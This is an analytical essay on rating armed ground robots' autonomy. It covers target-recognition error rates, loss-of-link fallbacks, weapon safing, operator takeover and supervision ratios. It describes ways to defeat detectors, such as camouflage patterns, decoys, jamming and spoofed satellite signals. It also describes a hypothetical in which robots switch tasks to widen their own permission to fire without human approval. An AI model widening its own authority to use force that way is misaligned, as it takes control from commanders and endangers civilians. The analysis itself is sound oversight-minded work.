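At level 3 the commander exercises much of her judgement in setting the parameters. She may know that her own company has no trucks north of the junction and that the farmer drives a tractor. The robots don't need to identify whose side a truck is on, because she has chosen a place and a period in which any truck with a machine gun is probably hostile. According to Work, American designers similarly limited their autonomous weapons with a library of approved targets, a search area and a time limit. The weakness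 is that the robots will apply the parameters to cases she didn't think of, such as a gun truck whose crew is trying to surrender.

"Conditional on task" removes these limits, so the machine has to infer them. Screening a junction means watching it and reporting, so a sensible level 4 robot would hardly ever fire. But a robot at level 4 for decisions also chooses its own tasks. When the vehicles in the example leave the track and head for the farm, the robots might switch from screening to delaying the enemy, a task that normally involves shooting. They would then have widened their own permission to fire without a human approving either the shot or the change of task.

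The robots would also have to work out who is hostile. Milani suggests that probabilistic software could estimate an enemy's location, mission and intent from clues such as the direction and type of incoming fire. The software would produce a probability, such as an 80% chance that the vehicles mean to attack. Somebody still has to decide whether 80% is enough to open fire, and if a human sets that threshold beforehand, it is again a parameter.

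At level 5 even the task no longer limits the robots. The mission was to warn the company. A burst of fire would certainly wake everyone at the farm and might gain them a few minutes, but it would also show the enemy that there was something worth guarding. The mission statement doesn't specify which matters more. Under the land scale, a level 5 machine must also be able to make this choice in all scenarios, including at night and among refugees.

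A commander could still set an outer boundary for a level 4 or 5 machine, and Milani doesn't say how this would affect the rating. It seems reasonable to base the rating on who decided what counts as a target. If a human fixed the target types in advance, the machine is at level 3, however sophisticated its method of choosing among them. If the machine derives the target types from its task, it is at level 4, even when it operates within a boundary.

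### In, on and out of the loop

Scharre and Horowitz, like Vine, describe human control by a person's place in a "loop", but they apply the terms specifically to selecting and engaging targets. A person is "in the loop" if they have decided on the specific targets. They are "on the loop" if the weapon selects the targets and they can halt it. "Out of the loop" means that nobody can monitor the weapon and step in.

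Levels 0 to 2 have a human in the loop. Levels 3 to 5 could each have a human on the loop or out of it, and the land scale doesn't distinguish the two. CAPTOR, a deep-water mine that the US Navy fielded in 1979, listened for submarines with a particular acoustic signature and released a torpedo at them with no human oversight. The Patriot air defence system in automatic mode also engages by preset rules, but its crew can take back control. By analogy, both are at level 3 for targeting.

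The land scale also has no entry for a veto window, the time a supervisor has to stop the shot after the machine chooses a target. Milani includes the power to override or abort among the controls that the Red Cross wants, and he says that the main difficulty with a human on the loop is transmitting enough data for someone to review and intervene, but his table covers neither point. The interaction frequency at level 3, tens of minutes, suggests that the supervisor would usually be doing something else when the machine picked a target.

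A supervisor "on the loop" isn't guaranteed a useful veto either. Scharre and Horowitz concede that the supervisor of a fast defensive weapon may be able to prevent later wrong engagements but not the first. Those supervisors sit beside the weapon and can physically shut it off, whereas the operator of the two robots is 800 metres away, connected by radio.

A truck approaching the junction at 15 metres per second covers the last 300 metres in 20 seconds. Suppose the robots announce a target and wait 10 seconds before firing. With the link delay of two to three seconds that CSIS reports for drones in Ukraine, the operator has about seven seconds to look at the picture, notice a mistake and stop the shot, which is just about possible for someone already watching the screen. A rater who gives level 3 or above should also record whether a supervisor can stop a shot, how long the window is and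 whether the weapon may fire after the link fails.

### How well machines recognise targets

From level 3 upward, the machine's ability to recognise a target determines what it shoots at. Milani wrote in 2020 that the best recognition software did badly on anything its training images didn't represent well. Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest this is still true, although the software has improved.

In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of uncamouflaged military vehicle. They scored it by mean average precision, which combines how reliably a detector finds and names objects with how accurately it outlines them. The detector scored 86.6 out of 100 on new photographs of uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 on camouflaged ones. Branches and other foliage lowered the score most, followed by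 netting.

When Stein and colleagues used an AI image editor to add camouflage to some of the training photographs, the score on real camouflage rose to 69.9. Drawing black bars across the photographs instead raised it to 62.6, so part of the gain came from practice with half-hidden vehicles. The test set had only 303 camouflaged images, most of them ground-level close-ups in which the vehicle was easy to see. The detector mainly struggled to tell similar vehicles apart, but a robot looking across a field would also have to find them.

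Detectors not trained on military images do much worse. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of detector on military footage from France and Norway that none of them could have seen before. The best score was 29.3 out of 100, even though the detectors only had to label objects "person" or "vehicle", and a tank and a family car both counted as vehicles. Some of the errors that lowered the scores hardly matter in practice, such as drawing a box around a tank but leaving out the gun barrel. But on objects smaller than 32 by 32 pixels seen from the air, no detector reached 10 on a stricter version of the score. With a camera 1,920 pixels wide and a 60-degree view, a person standing 200 metres away is about 15 pixels tall and 4 wide. A zoom lens would help, but it would show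 less of the field.

Specialized training can also make software more fragile. In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP, a family of AI models that match images with text, on 18 types of military vehicle. One model named the type correctly in 55.6% of clear images, and in 88.0% after they trained its final layer on military examples. They then covered the images with simulated snow, from none to total. Averaged over that range, the original model kept 54% of its accuracy and the retrained version 36%. This gives an average accuracy of about 30% for the original and 32% for the retrained version, so the snow removed nearly all the benefit of the training. Scattered rain and snow also did more harm than solid obstacles such as bars. A buyer who saw only the results for clear images would not have known about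 either effect.

Enemies will also try to fool the software. CSIS reports that both sides in Ukraine use inflatable tanks and false artillery positions, which confuse algorithms and human operators alike. Its interviewees also say AI spots decoys that deceive the human eye. Both may be true at different times, since Ukrainian engineers keep retraining their models as the decoys change. CSIS gives no error rate for decoys. It reports that drones with autonomous navigation hit their targets 70 to 80% of the time, up from 10 to 20%, but a human had already chosen the target, so this is evidence about steering.

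*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) describes vehicle patterns that reduce detectors' performance but look unremarkable to people. So far these patterns exist only as edits to digital images. Milani proposed a similar defense for soldiers against robots, using camouflage made of stickers that can be replaced as the software adapts.

None of these tests covers the whole identify step. A detector that recognises a T-72 tank perfectly still can't determine whose it is, because both Russia and Ukraine use T-72s. Identifying the type of vehicle also doesn't show whether its crew has surrendered.

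### When real targets are rare

Even a detector much better than these could be wrong most of the time when it reports a target. In an example with invented numbers, the robots see 1,000 objects in an afternoon, 10 of which are valid targets. The software recognises 95% of the valid targets and mistakes 2% of the other objects for targets.

- Correct identifications: 95% of 10, or about 10.
- False identifications: 2% of 990, or about 20.

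About two thirds of the identifications are therefore wrong. In general, if *p* is the proportion of objects that are valid targets, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the proportion of identifications that are correct is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*). Here it is 9.5 / (9.5 + 19.8), or 32%.

Detecting every real target would barely help, raising the share of correct identifications to only 34%. For 90% to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.1%. Adding ten decoys that the software couldn't tell from real targets would cause nine or ten more mistakes.

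At level 2 the operator would receive about 30 requests to fire and should refuse 20 of them. An operator who caught nine mistakes in ten would still approve two wrong shots. At level 3 there is no such check. The limit of two engagements in the sample permission would hold down the total harm, but if the robots fired at the first two targets they identified, the chance that at least one was wrong would be about 90%. (This assumes that the mistakes are independent and come in random order.)

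The result depends heavily on the share of objects that are valid targets. If half of the 1,000 objects were valid targets, the same software would make 475 correct identifications and 10 false ones, so 98% of its identifications would be correct. A test range with many targets and little else will therefore make a weapon look far more reliable than it would be at a quiet junction.

### Light weapons and empty ground

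Milani accepts that machines discriminate poorly and wants to limit the damage they can do. In the short to medium term, he wants small robots of 20 to perhaps 100 kilograms with small-calibre guns. He argues that a robot that identifies targets badly should be unarmed, carry non-lethal weapons or work only where there are no civilians. If software can't tell combatants from non-combatants precisely enough, he wants the two groups physically separated.

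Light weapons reduce the harm from each mistake, since a machine gun won't destroy a farmhouse. But they don't make mistakes less frequent, and a rifle bullet can still kill a farmer. The total harm also depends on the number of robots, and Milani imagines about 20 for a group of eight soldiers.

Small calibres also make target identification harder. A light gun does little damage to an armoured vehicle, so it is mainly useful against people and soft-skinned vehicles. Few civilian objects are shaped like a tank, but a soldier and a shepherd may differ only in what they are carrying. Scharre and Horowitz wrote that the supervised defensive weapons in service in 2015 targeted missiles, rockets and aircraft, not people, but noted conflicting reports about one South Korean sentry robot.

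Separation is the stronger half of the answer because it raises the proportion of valid targets among the things a weapon encounters. It worked well for CAPTOR because the deep sea has no civilians in it, the mine ignored surface ships, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. On land, an area seldom stays empty, and people travelling on tracks pass through the junctions. A commander might keep civilians away from a junction for an afternoon, but someone would have to keep checking that it was clear.

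Keeping civilians away also does not protect friendly troops, or enemies who are wounded or surrendering. Milani proposes, among other uses, leaving robots behind to delay an enemy while human scouts withdraw. For some of that time, friendly soldiers could be moving through the area where the robots look for targets. At level 2 an operator could hold fire until the scouts were clear, but at level 3 their safety would depend on the time window being right, and withdrawals rarely run to schedule.

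### Could machines keep the law better than soldiers?

Some roboticists think machines could eventually do better than the people they replace. Milani cites Ronald Arkin, who has long worked on the ethics of armed robots and argues that they could follow the laws of war more faithfully than humans because they have no instinct to survive. A robot could in principle wait to be sure of a target, even if the enemy destroyed it in the meantime. It also feels no fear or desire for revenge, which can drive soldiers to excessive force and crimes, and combat stress does not distort how it takes in new information.

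Evidence suggests that human targeting has plenty of room for improvement. Work cites an analysis of operations in Afghanistan in which misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused. Humans made most of those misidentifications. In 1988, the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard, while its commanders were dealing with several threats at once. Work thinks better automation might have prevented the shootdown.

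These cases support automated help with identification, but they don't show that a machine should fire without human approval. Humans made most of the targeting decisions in Afghanistan, so we would expect them to have made most of the mistakes. A fair comparison would give people and software the same scenes, but no such comparison is reported for the recognition tests above. Fear also explains only some errors, since a calm soldier can mistake a shovel for a rifle, and so can software.

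Critics of the argument can also point out that a machine lacks pity and doubt as well as fear. Soldiers sometimes hold fire because something seems wrong, or refuse a plainly criminal order. A robot would follow unlawful parameters as reliably as lawful ones. Milani accepts part of this point when he says that ethical use also depends on the character of the people in command. Machine errors could also spread more widely than one frightened soldier's misjudgment, because every robot with the same software could make the same mistake on the same day.

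Another objection, which Arkin himself acknowledges, is that governments may go to war more readily if they don't expect to lose soldiers. The objection also applies to remotely controlled robots, so it isn't specific to level 3.

However, much the same is true of Arkin's main argument. A robot at level 2 is just as expendable as one at level 3, and its operator sits somewhere safer than the front line, so the operator can let the enemy shoot first and take time to look again. Much of the benefit of removing fear therefore comes from keeping the human out of danger, which is possible without giving up human approval. Remote operators can still be tired, angry or overloaded, so part of his argument still holds. But the best reasons to go from level 2 to level 3 are probably practical. Jamming may cut the link to the operator, or the target may leave no time to ask for approval, though neither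 makes the machine better at identifying whom it is about to shoot.

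## Rating operating conditions and recovery from failure

When jamming cuts the radio link to an armed robot, part of the robot has in effect failed, and the robot may also be outside the conditions it was designed for. The land scale lists these two problems in separate columns, failure recovery and scenario. They are easier to rate together because, in J3016, either one triggers the fallback, and the level depends on whether a human or the system carries it out.

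### The fallback sequence in a car

When a radar sensor fails in a car driving itself at level 3, the system issues a request to intervene and slows down while the user puts down her book and takes the wheel. If the car is still drivable, she can drive on. If it isn't, she has to bring it to a "minimal risk condition", J3016's term for a stable, safer stop.

Some failures occur without a request to intervene. When a tyre bursts, for example, the user feels the car pull to one side and has to respond. SAE International requires her to be "receptive" to such signs, which is less demanding than monitoring, just as a person can hear a fire alarm without having watched it.

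At level 4, nobody has to be receptive to a request to take over. If a computing module fails, the system switches to a spare, drives to the shoulder, turns on the hazard lights and calls for help. Depending on what still works, it may instead stop in its lane or drive back to its depot.

As a last resort, many cars could also brake to a halt wherever they are if a level 3 user never responds or a total power failure disables a level 4 system. SAE International calls this a failure mitigation strategy and gives no credit for it, because it happens after the automated driving system has disengaged or broken down. By the same reasoning, a robot that merely stops when its computer crashes gets no credit in the failure recovery column.

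### Recovery on the land scale

Below level 4, a human remains the fallback. Milani doesn't define the machine's "basic" recovery at level 2 or its "more robust" recovery at level 3.

The junction example suggests how recovery might differ by level. If one of the two robots slides into the ditch on its way out, at level 2 it might reverse and try again before calling the operator. A level 3 robot has a whole task to do rather than a point to reach, so it might look for another crossing, or leave both tracks to the other robot, before calling. A level 4 robot should never need to call.

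A robot can't repair its own broken track, so level 4 recovery can't mean repair. J3016 would require only that the robot reach a minimal risk condition. The land scale has no such end state, so a rater should ask the maker to name one for each kind of failure, and give level 4 only if the machine can reach all of them without help.

Even basic recovery requires the machine to detect that something is wrong. Michael Pilling, a researcher in the Australian defence department, recommended common standards for this in *Issues Regarding the Future Application of Autonomous Systems to Command and Control* (2015). He wanted machines to monitor and maintain their own health as far as possible, starting at the lower levels of automation. He called a system with this ability "autonomic", but the Australian strategy documents use the word differently.

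Failures are likely to be common. Milani advises soldiers facing enemy robots to give ground if they can, because the machines will get lost, get stuck, run out of power or break down, probably more often than a human or an animal would.

Levels 2 and 3 differ only in degree, so a number helps to mark the boundary between them. If a machine runs into a problem every *T* minutes and solves a share *r* of those problems alone, it needs a human every *T* / (1 − *r*) minutes.

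In the mixed-terrain trial by Jiao and colleagues, GPT-5's help raised the distance between interventions from 69 to 413 metres. If problems arose equally often with and without GPT-5, the robot with GPT-5 solved roughly five in six. At 2 metres per second, the speed of the junction robots, driving 413 metres takes about three and a half minutes. To drive for 20 minutes at that speed without an intervention, which is roughly level 3, the robot would have to solve about 34 problems in 35.

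This calculation covers only time spent driving, and a parked robot can't drive into a dead end. The trial counted navigation trouble, but an armed robot in service would also have broken tracks, dirty lenses and flat batteries. A useful reliability figure would count each kind of failure separately and include the share that the robot recovered from without help.

### Writing design conditions for a land machine

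Three operating conditions can be enough for a vehicle on quiet roads. SAE International gives the example of a driverless vehicle that operates only within a military base, only in daylight and at no more than 25 miles per hour (40 km/h). A land weapon needs more conditions. The limits below are an invented example for the junction robots.

| Condition | Limit | Sign that the robot is leaving it |
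|---|---|---|
| Terrain | Fields and tracks, slopes under 20 degrees, water under 30 cm deep | Tilt, wheel slip |
| Weather | Visibility over 300 metres, no snow on the ground | Shorter laser range |
| Light | Daylight and dusk | Dark camera image |
| Satellite navigation | Gaps of up to 10 minutes | Growing uncertainty about position |
| Jamming | Loss of satellite signals or radio, but not both | Lost signals; false satellite signals may give no sign |
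| Data link | Delay under half a second, gaps of up to 30 seconds | Late or missing messages |
| Civilians | None within 300 metres while the gun is live | No reliable sign |
| Enemy action | Rifle fire, smoke for up to 2 minutes | Sudden loss of a sensor, or no sign at all |

The limit on delay matters most for the gun. US Army researchers quoted in Mobility Engineering Technology's *Killer Robots* want the operator of a remote machine gun to see the target and fire as close to real time as possible, whether over radio, fibre or copper. CSIS reports a delay of two to three seconds for drones in Ukraine, during which a truck moving at 15 metres per second travels 30 to 45 metres. The half-second limit would therefore rule out such a link for aimed fire at moving trucks, though the link might be fine for marking a waypoint.

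All eight conditions have to hold at the same time. If each held 90% of the time, independently of the others, the robots would be within their design conditions only 43% of the time. Bad conditions tend to occur together, as rain and mud do, so the true figure would probably be higher.

The table's third column matters because, under J3016, level 3 and 4 features should monitor and enforce their own operating limits. A brief change in conditions doesn't necessarily count as exceeding those limits. SAE International describes a car that needs visible lane lines but gets past a short faded stretch by following a map or the car ahead, and requests help only when the lines stay hidden for longer. A robot could likewise keep operating through a puff of smoke.

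Changes in operating conditions are more dangerous when the robot does not detect them. A receiver can detect when jamming blocks its satellite signals, but a false signal can look normal while shifting the robot's estimated position by several hundred metres. Milani explains that robots usually calculate how uncertain they are about their position, so one that also tracks its wheel movement might detect the conflict with the false signal. Robots have no comparable check for civilians, so a human has to watch for them, and at level 3 that human may look in only every half hour.

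Milani's entry in the scenario column for levels 1 to 4 is just "some scenarios", so two level 3 machines could have no operating conditions in common. One might work in open desert by day, with satellite navigation and a radio, and the other in woods at night, without satellite navigation, connected by fibre-optic cable. A commander who knows a machine's level but not its list of conditions therefore knows very little about whether it will work where she needs it.

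### Can a machine work in all scenarios?

At level 5, J3016 requires a system to drive wherever a typically skilled human could reasonably drive within its region of the world. A system can still be at level 5 if legal or business reasons keep it out of Canada.

The land scale sets no such benchmark, but an obvious substitute is any situation a trained crew could handle. Under that standard, a small robot would not have to cross an anti-tank ditch, because a tank's crew could not cross it either.

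Even so, battlefields differ from roads because an enemy will look for whatever the machine handles badly and produce more of it. Milani lists cheap ways to do this: wire, ditches and netting, smoke, lasers that blind optical sensors, false satellite signals, and glass, which cameras and laser scanners have trouble detecting. His camouflage stickers are another example.

Some of these tricks would also stop a human crew, but the stickers would not, because a soldier would still recognize the truck under them. One trick that stops only the machine is enough to show that it can't do everything a crew can. Its makers may find a remedy, but the enemy will then try something else.

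Under J3016, a machine could keep its level 5 label after such an episode. That seems tolerable for a car, whose makers can learn about most difficult roads in advance. For a weapon, "all scenarios" also includes countermeasures that nobody has invented yet. A rater would do better to give the weapon level 4, list the conditions and countermeasures it has faced, and date the list.

### When the link drops at the junction

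A car stopped on the shoulder is fairly safe, but a robot stopped in a battle is an easy target, and the enemy may capture it along with its gun and radio. Stopping also interrupts the robot's job, which may endanger the people who depend on it. SAE International's minimal risk condition only lowers the risk of a crash, so military land machines need a different test, such as which action puts the fewest people at risk.

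Suppose that at 15:30 both robots lose contact with their operator, 800 metres behind them. They don't know whether the cause is a faulty aerial, a lorry parked in the way or jamming before an attack. Four responses are possible:

| Response | What it preserves | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | The operator knows where to look for the robots | They may stop in the open, and they can't report what they see |
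| Hold fire | Nobody dies because of a mistake that the operator can't stop | The enemy can pass the robots or capture them |
| Withdraw | The robots, and perhaps the link as they get closer | Nobody watches the junction, and soldiers may mistake the robots for an attack |
| Continue | The watch on both tracks | The robots work from old orders, and their warnings reach nobody |

Holding fire concerns the gun and the other three concern movement, so the robots can hold fire and also do one of the others.

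Withdrawing is risky because the drive back takes nearly seven minutes, and a truck at 15 metres per second covers the same distance in 53 seconds. Any predictable response to lost contact also gives an enemy some control over the robots. If they always withdraw when the link drops, for example, the enemy can clear them from the junction at any time by switching on a jammer.

Continuing after losing contact works best when a task doesn't depend on constant communication. Robotics 24/7's *10 Ground Robots in Development and Testing for Military Applications* describes a technique from US Army and University of Nebraska researchers in which small wheeled robots share tasks within a bounded area and keep working when communication is interrupted. But the junction robots are there to warn the company, so they are of little use if they keep watching but can't report what they see, although their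 silence may alert the operator.

A mixed plan would be better. Both robots hold fire at once and keep watching for two minutes, in case the link comes back. Then one drives towards the operator until it regains contact and reports, while the other stays and records. If there is still no contact after ten minutes, the second robot follows along a route the company knows.

The plan doesn't make the robots level 4, because the operator chose every step beforehand. It would be a reasonable level 3 design, although the two-minute wait is risky because a truck could reach the farm before the first robot sets off.

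### Making the weapon safe

The land scale has one entry for failure recovery at each level, but a robot's driving and firing need different responses to a fault. It may be best for the robot to keep moving, but the gun should normally stop firing until someone knows what has happened.

The patent *Robot deployed weapon system and safing method* (Deguire, Morin and Platt, 2011) describes a remotely controlled robot with an onboard device that can interrupt the gun's firing circuit. The robot makes the gun safe if the operator presses a stop switch or the control link degrades. A second operator unit with its own kill switch also communicates with the device, so the operator can still make the gun safe if the main controls fail.

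A kill switch can't help if the enemy jams its signal too, so the robot has to make its gun safe automatically when it loses the signal. The designers must decide how long the loss should last before this happens. A threshold of half a second would disable the gun whenever trees briefly blocked the signal, while a threshold of five minutes would leave it live through most of an engagement.

At level 2 in targeting, losing the link is enough to stop new shots once any existing approval has lapsed. At level 3, the robots can keep firing within their preset parameters without any contact. They hold fire when they lose contact only if designed to, and the land scale's level 3 entries don't require this. At levels 4 and 5, "automated recovery" could even mean that a gun that has shut down after a fault puts itself back into action.

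One argument against making the gun safe whenever contact fails is that an enemy could then disable it by jamming the link. Milani holds that robots shouldn't rely on their communications, and he wants some of them to delay an enemy while human scouts withdraw. Jamming would leave those scouts without protection. But Milani also reports that the Red Cross wants fail-safe and deactivation mechanisms, and a robot that keeps firing without contact can't be told that the scouts are now in front of it.

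For the junction, holding fire is clearly better, since the robots can still do much of their job unarmed. For the delaying task, the better choice depends on how sure the commander is that only enemies will come that way. In both cases, a level profile should have separate entries for movement recovery and weapon recovery. The weapon entry should record what makes the gun safe, how quickly, and whether a human has to rearm it.

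### Can a distant human take over?

At level 3 of the land scale, the human fallback interacts with the machine only once every few tens of minutes, normally from a distance. J3016 allows a remote fallback only if that person can notice evident failures, but a robot's remote operator can't feel a track come off. Unless the robot detects the failure and the link transmits the alarm, the operator may not learn of it for half an hour.

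Taking over also requires situation awareness, which Pilling defines as perceiving the surroundings, understanding what they mean and projecting what will happen next. An operator who has been busy with something else has to rebuild all three.

In *Modeling Operator Performance Considering Autonomy Level in Partially Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), Cossitt, Patel and colleagues studied a related problem with US Army support. They recruited 180 people online and got usable data from 150, in five groups of 30. Each participant used a keyboard to supervise a simulated military vehicle during an 11-minute drive through an evacuated city. The vehicle's hatches were closed, so participants saw the road only on a screen. They also answered questions on a second screen, at a rate that rose from 2 to 20 a minute.

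The first group drove without help. The second had adaptive cruise control, the third also had lane keeping, the fourth also had automatic turns, and the fifth also had avoidance of stationary obstacles. Three times per drive something sudden happened, such as a pedestrian running into the road or a truck pulling out. No version of the automation could handle these events, and everyone had been told to intervene.

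More sudden events ended in a collision in the fifth group than in any other. The number differed significantly between groups (*p* < 0.001), and every significant difference between two groups involved the fifth. The fourth group avoided collisions as well as any other, even though its vehicle drove itself nearly as much as the fifth group's. Its members had to steer round an obstacle about once a minute, and Cossitt and colleagues think this kept them engaged.

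That explanation is plausible, but members of the fourth group may have been better prepared rather than more alert, because they also spent the drive practising steering round things, which is the skill the sudden events tested. The other results don't show which explanation is right. Members of the fourth group rated their own situation awareness higher than members of the first two groups rated theirs, but questions that tested awareness during the drive showed no significant difference between groups.

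An earlier experiment with a steady two questions a minute had shown the same pattern of collisions. *Developing a Model of Driver Performance, Situation Awareness, and Cognitive Load*, by Cossitt, Patel and colleagues, reported this pattern as a relationship between performance and level of automation. The earlier experiment adds less support than it seems to, because the same people took part in both experiments, each with the same automation both times.

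Neither result is a direct test of level 3 on the land scale. The participants weren't selected as soldiers, they were supposed to watch constantly, and the vehicle gave no request to intervene. A good alarm would probably have helped. In other respects the experiment was easier than the operator's job at the junction, since participants supervised only one vehicle and sudden events came about three minutes apart. If attention lapses that quickly, an operator who hasn't looked at a robot for half an hour is unlikely to catch a failure that triggers no alarm.

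Pilots had similar trouble much earlier. In *Human Sergeants, Robot Soldiers*, Barnett and Holmquist reviewed the evidence from aviation for the US Army, which was planning to have soldiers direct robots. In 1985 an engine on a Boeing 747 gradually lost power at 41,000 feet, and the autopilot compensated until it no longer could. The crew hadn't realised how serious the problem was, and the aircraft fell 30,000 feet before they regained control. A robot that steers increasingly hard to compensate for a slipping track could similarly hide a failure.

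Barnett and Holmquist also point out that operators are less likely to notice a failure when the automation is more reliable, because they check it less often. Before operators can take over, they have to work out how much of the task the machine has already done. In one study Barnett and Holmquist cite, pilots returned to manual control with little difficulty in routine flight but made numerous errors in abnormal conditions. This is a concern for land weapons that rely on manual control as a fallback, because soldiers will mostly need it under fire.

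One remedy is to give the operator small tasks, like those the fourth group had with the obstacles. But an operator who has to act every minute is no longer working at level 3. A check every ten minutes would fit level 3, though the experiment doesn't show whether that would be enough.

The robot can also give its operator more time to take over. J3016 allows several seconds, which suits a driver who is already in her seat. The operator of the junction robots might need 10 seconds to respond to an alarm, 5 to see which robot sent it, and 30 to find out where the robot is, what it has seen and whether its gun is safe. With a link delay of three seconds, the total is 48 seconds, in which a moving robot would travel almost 100 metres. These times are guesses, but if they are roughly right, the robot has to keep itself and everyone near it safe for about a minute after most failures. A level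 3 land robot would therefore need much of the self-sufficiency that J3016 requires only from level 4.

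## Working out how much supervision each level needs

While an operator takes over one failing robot, the others have to operate without her supervision. The land scale addresses this in its last two columns, supervisory oversight and interaction frequency. At level 2, one person oversees fewer than five machines, with minutes between contacts. By level 5, one person oversees teams of teams, and contacts are tens of hours apart.

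Milani gives no measurements to support these figures, and he doesn't specify whether he is counting contacts per machine or per operator. If each machine needs contact every five minutes, an operator with five machines has a contact every minute on average. If the operator has a contact only every five minutes, each of the five machines runs alone for about 25 minutes, which seems closer to level 3. Counting per machine seems better, because the figure then stays the same when the operator gets another machine.

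### Neglect time, interaction time and fan-out

Researchers who study how people work with robots use the term "fan-out" for the number of robots one person can operate effectively at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derived it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after its operator turns away. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get it working well again, including time to think. In its usual form, the formula is:

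fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

A robot that runs for four minutes and then needs one minute of attention has a fan-out of 4 / 1 + 1 = 5. The operator deals with one robot while the other four run. A teleoperated robot has almost no neglect time, so its fan-out is about 1, which matches level 1 of the land scale.

Both times depend on more than the robot. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood had groups of eight people compete for cash prizes, with each person using 18 robots to search simulated mazes. They measured fan-out as the average number of robots active at one time. Robots that could plan a path round nearby obstacles had a fan-out of 9.1 in mazes with an obstacle density of 22%, but 5.1 at 35%. A simpler type that bounced off obstacles had a fan-out of 4.4 at its slowest speed and 1.6 at five times that speed, because a faster robot gets into trouble sooner.

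A manufacturer can therefore improve a robot's interaction frequency by testing it at low speed on open ground, so a rater should ask for the speed and terrain along with the interval. The simulated robots also never crashed, so Olsen and Wood think people trusted them more than they would trust real ones.

Longer neglect times don't help if the orders take too long to write. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that works alone for a long time but needs instructions in formal logic, which take so much effort to write that the operator gains nothing. Level 4 could have this problem. If a mission order takes 30 minutes to prepare and keeps a robot busy for three hours, the fan-out is 7. A level 3 robot that works for 20 minutes on a one-minute order has a fan-out of 21.

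### Queues and unnoticed problems

The formula gives an upper limit, since it assumes that the operator is busy every second and that no two robots need attention at once. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which performance dropped significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. At 70%, the operator in the example could handle three and a half robots rather than five.

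Several robots can also need help at once. Suppose each of the five robots has a one in five chance of needing attention at any given moment, independently of the others. The operator would be idle 33% of the time, but 26% of the time two or more robots would need attention and all but one would have to wait. In combat the problems wouldn't be independent, because one jammer or burst of fire could affect all five robots.

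Cummings and Mitchell add this waiting to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each robot in the example waits one minute for its operator, the fan-out drops from 5 to 3.

Twelve people, most of them officers or officer cadets, tested the idea by each supervising four simulated aircraft attacking air defences. Including waiting time cut the predicted number of aircraft per operator by 36 to 67%, depending on the software that helped the operator plan. Queues caused an average of 35 seconds of waiting, while operators failing to notice that an aircraft needed them caused 264 seconds. Only three people used each version of the software, so the exact percentages are weak evidence. But it is plausible that operators miss aircraft that need them, and the problem would be worse on the ground, where a robot may not detect its own problem and so may never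 alert the operator.

The formula also assumes that the robots work independently. If one robot provides cover while another crosses a road, the operator has to keep track of both until the crossing is over.

### An infantry section with 20 robots

Milani describes how a section of eight soldiers might fight with robots. Up to four soldiers each control four or five robots, for a total of about 20. Milani writes that someone supervising five robots can do little else. Up to two other soldiers handle resupply and maintenance. The section commander and one more soldier back up the controllers, watch the fight through a drone and keep the radio links working. All eight stay in a secure area away from the close combat.

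A rough calculation supports him. If each of a controller's five robots needs a contact every 5 minutes, the controller has 60 contacts an hour. At an assumed 40 seconds each, these take 40 minutes, or 67% of the controller's time, just under the 70% limit. If each robot needs a contact only every 20 minutes, as at level 3, the controller has 15 contacts an hour, which take 17% of the time. One controller could then, in theory, handle all 20 robots, because that would also mean 60 contacts an hour. The main saving level 3 offers an army is that it frees three more soldiers for other work.

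The section doesn't quite match the table, because level 2 allows "fewer than five" machines per person and some of these controllers have five. A fifth machine doesn't move a system up to level 3, and the difference is too small to matter because neither number comes from a measurement.

Approving engagements matters more. A level 2 controller has to approve every shot, and the 60 contacts don't include these approvals. In the earlier junction example, two robots produced about 30 requests to fire in an afternoon, counting both the software's mistakes and its correct identifications. At the same rate, five robots would produce about 75 requests, or 19 an hour over four hours. If each took 30 seconds to check, the controller would be busy 82% of the time. With four robots this would fall to 66%, so four seems to be the limit under these assumptions.

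The requests would also tend to come in bursts. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, describes a 2004 model which predicted that an operator whose only job is to authorise weapon release for drones would be overloaded at 13 drones. The review also describes an experiment with four, six or eight simulated drones, in which the number of targets affected people's sense of workload more than the number of drones did. A figure for machines per person therefore means little without the expected number of engagements.

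Milani's two backup supervisors look like a sensible precaution. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo simulated several operators sharing control of many robots, and their results suggest that operators may be more effective when they work below their maximum capacity. A planner who uses level 3 to cut the section to one fully loaded controller would lose this spare capacity.

### Giving orders, watching and stepping in

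The interaction frequency column has one interval for three activities, which are giving orders, monitoring and standing ready to intervene. At the junction, the operator might order the robots to screen until 18:00 and give no further orders for four hours. Judged by how often she gives orders, the robots look like level 4. But if their guns are live, she may watch their cameras the whole time, which is constant contact, as at level 0 or 1. And if she is supposed to be able to veto a shot, she has to be ready to act within seconds, even if she rarely does.

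A rating should give three figures: the time between orders, the share of the operator's time spent watching the machine, and the time she needs to stop it once something goes wrong. The first shows how much planning the machine does, and the other two show how many machines she can supervise.

In their experiments, Olsen and Wood first measured how long each simulated robot could run by itself, but people consistently left the robots alone for less time than that. People watched the robots, saw them heading for dead ends and redirected them early. They also gave the robots shorter goals than necessary because they didn't trust the robots to solve small problems. Soldiers will probably do the same with a new machine, so a neglect time measured without soldiers is likely to be too long.

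### Engagements between contacts

The interval between contacts also limits how soon a human can find out that a machine is shooting at the wrong things. In the table below, each robot engages a target once an hour, a team has five robots, and five teams make up a "team of teams". These numbers are invented, but the intervals fit Milani's column.

| Level | Time between contacts | Robots | Engagements between contacts |
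|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 minutes | 5 | 1 or 2 |
| 4 | 3 hours | 25 | 75 |
| 5 | 30 hours | 25 | 750 |

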